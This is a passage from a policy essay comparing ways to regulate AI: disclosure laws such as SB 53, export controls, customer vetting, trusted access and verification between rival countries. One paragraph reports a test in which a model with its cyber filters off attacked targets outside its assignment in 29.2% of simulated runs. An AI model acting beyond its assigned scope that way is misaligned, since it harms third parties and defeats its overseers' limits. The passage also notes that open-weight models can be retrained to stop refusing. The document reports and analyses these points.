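California moved partly in this direction with SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, a year after the veto. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenues above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). These companies must adopt written safety frameworks and report safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). They must also publish reports on their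 models, whereas the EU makes developers report directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. It doesn't make developers liable for harm that others cause with their models. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists concessions to opponents, including dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Curl and Rozenshtein put the maximum penalty at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties. The state can penalise a company for breaking its safety framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it. The law's effect therefore depends mostly on whether journalists, investors and legislators react to what companies disclose.

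New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies only to large developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted when the act was still a bill. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Because the deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, it does not push the company to look for incidents sooner.

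The main gap in this approach is small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders, a rule for the five or ten largest American developers won't cover those models. They are less worried that a large developer might split into several small ones to avoid the rule, because courts already know how to deal with such splits in banking and labour law.

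Ball has also proposed a voluntary version, in which private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) is sceptical about how independent such certifiers would be. A developer that can choose among competing certifiers has a reason to pick a lenient one, although Ball includes safeguards against this. The scheme also removes some of the pressure that lawsuits would put on developers, so it helps only if the certifiers are demanding.

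### User: prosecution, customer checks and export lists

Rules about users burden only the people who decide to do harm. Curl and Rozenshtein think these rules work best against intentional misuse, when the threat of punishment is credible. But punishment comes after the harm, and offenders can hide behind anonymous accounts and foreign servers. If the police catch one fraudster in 100, a fine has to be about 100 times the average gain to make fraud unprofitable, and few fraudsters could pay it. A new Californian law, AB 316, does stop defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

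Customer checks are meant to stop people earlier. American banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss similar duties for websites that sell chemicals or laboratory equipment. An attacker may need these supplies no matter which model gave the instructions. Curl and Rozenshtein also describe legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's proposal that AI agents carry the equivalent of licence plates so that websites can tell when an agent is placing an order, though criminals would have a strong incentive to remove the plates.

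Export controls can target either users or goods. Suppliers need a licence to sell to organisations on the US government's Entity List, such as the Chinese company Huawei. The government's October 2022 rules instead restrict sales to China of chips above a certain performance, whoever the buyer is. A list of names spares harmless buyers, but a listed company can buy through a front company that isn't listed yet. Changing names doesn't get around restrictions on goods, but these also block harmless buyers such as hospitals, and manufacturers can design around them. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia sold China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower connection to other chips, until the government tightened the limits a year later.

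Both kinds of list need inspectors to enforce them. Ball wrote in 2025 that the responsible bureau had too little money and outdated computer systems, even though its work had support from both parties.

### One fraud, two kinds of model

Ball's example of 10,000 frauds a day shows how these rules would work together. Suppose a single gang commits all the frauds with agents that run on a hosted model. Fraud is already illegal, but the police would receive 10,000 separate complaints from many places. If somebody connected them, one set of arrests could end the scheme, so the police would have less detective work than the number of frauds suggests. Requiring companies to file impact assessments wouldn't help, because the gang wouldn't file one.

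The provider can see one account holding thousands of similar conversations with strangers. It closes the account, and the gang then needs time to open another. If an account lasts *L* days and a new one takes *S* days to obtain, the average number of frauds a day is

10,000 × *L* / (*L* + *S*).

| Account lasts | New account takes | Frauds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 day | 7,500 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 5,000 |
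| 3 days | 9 days | 2,500 |
| 1 day | 9 days | 1,000 |

Faster monitoring shortens the time a gang can use an account, and stricter customer checks make the account harder to replace. Together they prevent 90% of the frauds. But these controls would achieve very little against a gang that keeps spare accounts or steals them from honest customers, because it can switch as soon as it loses one.

If the gang instead downloads an open-weight model, it has no account to lose and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer could have acted only before release. SB 1047's shutdown duty wouldn't have applied, because the developer doesn't control the gang's copy. The scheme might not even count as a catastrophe under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.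 At $500 a victim, the gang would need 200 days to reach $1 billion, and all its frauds would have to count as one incident.

The remaining defences are outside the model, at banks, phone companies and social networks. If banks blocked 60% of the fraudulent payments, successful frauds would fall to 4,000 a day with the open-weight model, and from 1,000 to 400 with the well-guarded hosted one. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, because restricting attackers' tools also degrades them for everyone else. But defences can also disrupt legitimate payments. A bank that wrongly delayed one payment in 1,000 would hold up 100,000 of every 100 million.

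The table sets out what each kind of rule depends on.

| Target | Who must act, and when | What they know | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Companies before they deploy AI; police after a crime | The setting, or the victims' complaints | Criminals ignore the paperwork; prosecution comes late |
| Model | The developer, mostly before release | Test results, but not the customer's purpose | Thresholds miss capable small models; users can remove open-weight safeguards |
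| Maker | The developer and its regulator, continuously | Internal tests, security and incidents | Small developers fall outside; penalties may be too low |
| User | Providers and sellers at sign-up and during use; police afterwards | Identity and behaviour | False identities and stolen accounts; open-weight models have no sign-up |

### Intimate images and trusted access

Some newer measures combine several targets. AI-made sexual images of real people suit this approach because the harm is specific and a ban restricts honest users very little. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to both users and platforms, making it a crime to publish such images without consent and requiring platforms to remove them when notified. The EU's approach also involves the tool. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment to the AI Act bans AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material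 from 2 December 2026. The Act's prohibition on inferring emotions covers companies that sell systems for that purpose as well as people who use them, and a ban on this imagery would do the same if it took the same form.

Britain has concentrated on tools built for abuse. Its Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to create child sexual abuse images, and in December 2025 the government announced a ban on "nudification" apps. Such rules are easy to justify because a tool made only for abuse has no legitimate users to protect, but they don't easily apply to a general-purpose tool such as Grok.

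Trusted access combines control of the model with control of the user. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards for different users. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme. Vetting users could help with requests that look the same whether they come from criminals or security staff.

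There is little public evidence on how well AI companies vet people, and the absence of detected attacks on Fable and Mythos doesn't settle the question.

Radioactive materials provide a better test of vetting. In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented two companies and applied for licences to buy such materials. A state regulator wanted to visit one company's premises, so the investigators withdrew that application. The federal regulator licensed the other company within 28 days without visiting it. The investigators then altered the licence so that they could order much more than it allowed. Vetting seems to have worked only where the regulator planned to check in person instead of relying on documents, though each regulator was tested only once. An AI company that vets thousands of customers will be tempted to rely on documents.

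A provider that vets organisations also has to trust their staff. Suppose 100 organisations with trusted access each extend it to 1,000 employees. If one in 10,000 people intended serious harm, as in the first section's example, ten of these 100,000 users would. The provider therefore still needs to monitor individual use.

Vetting doesn't prevent accidents either, and trusted users may have fewer safeguards against them. The Next Web reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These simulations don't show how often this would happen in ordinary security work, but even an honest expert needs a secure place to run an unfiltered model.

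### Surveillance or concentration

Strong control of users requires watching them. Mowshowitz, quoted in Hyperdimensional, argues that regulating use leads naturally to "universal surveillance", because the government has to check what everybody does with everything. He thinks a rule that binds the laboratory instead leaves its customers free. Ball replies that this confuses use with conduct, and that theft and murder are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses.

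Ball's reply works for crimes society can survive and punish afterwards. It works much less well if anyone with a downloaded model could cause a disaster on the scale of Bostrom's "easy nukes". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that strict limits on using and possessing powerful models might be justified in such a world. But they warn that these limits would seriously threaten personal liberty, and doubt the limits would work without intensive cooperation between countries. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

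Hosted models shift some of the monitoring from the state to companies. A provider that looks for fraud has to analyse the conversations of millions of people who aren't committing any, including what they write about their health or marriage. Identity checks on customers link those conversations to legal names.

Control over models and makers has a different drawback: it leaves a few organisations to decide who gets the most powerful systems. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that regulators can watch a handful of developers more easily than dozens, but a mistake by a dominant developer does more damage, and large companies can lobby to weaken the rules that bind them. They add that with many developers, one may notice another's error, but competition may also lead them to cut corners.

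Trusted access makes this problem worse. Vetting can establish that a customer is a government agency, but not that the agency will respect people's rights. An intelligence service would pass almost any identity check, and it could do far more harm with a surveillance tool than most of the people the check excludes. Companies could refuse such customers, but then private executives would decide what a government can do, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his main worry about efforts to control AI is that they could lock society into a bad arrangement. A licensing system that only today's largest companies can satisfy would be one example.

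### What rivals would have to agree on

A national rule can relieve the pressure to race among a country's own developers, but only if it is strong enough to change what they do. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that rules about finished products work poorly in a race, because a desperate developer can break them and risk the consequences. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company that thought breaking the rules would win it a market worth hundreds of billions. Such rules also miss models that a company uses only internally.

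Even a strict national rule doesn't bind foreign rivals, and a government that fears falling behind them may weaken the rule or refuse to pass it. To remove this pressure, rival governments would have to agree on common limits and be able to check each other's compliance. Companies in one country need a similar arrangement if their government doesn't act. Ball notes that American developers that share safety information directly risk breaking competition law, so they need a neutral intermediary. An agreement to slow down together would probably carry a greater legal risk.

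Computing hardware is the easiest to check because it is physical and few companies can make the best chips. Ball describes proposals for extra components that would track a chip's location and security status. These could show that a country hadn't secretly moved 100,000 chips to a military site, but not what the chips were computing. Inspectors inside a laboratory could learn more, but they would also see its trade secrets, which would be valuable to a rival if the inspectors worked for one.

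Frequent inspections matter more than a single thorough one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 large data centres and secretly trains a forbidden model in one of them. If inspectors visit 20 at random once a year, they have a 20% chance of finding it. If they visit a new random 20 every month, the chance of finding it within the year rises to 93%. This assumes they would recognise forbidden training when they saw it.
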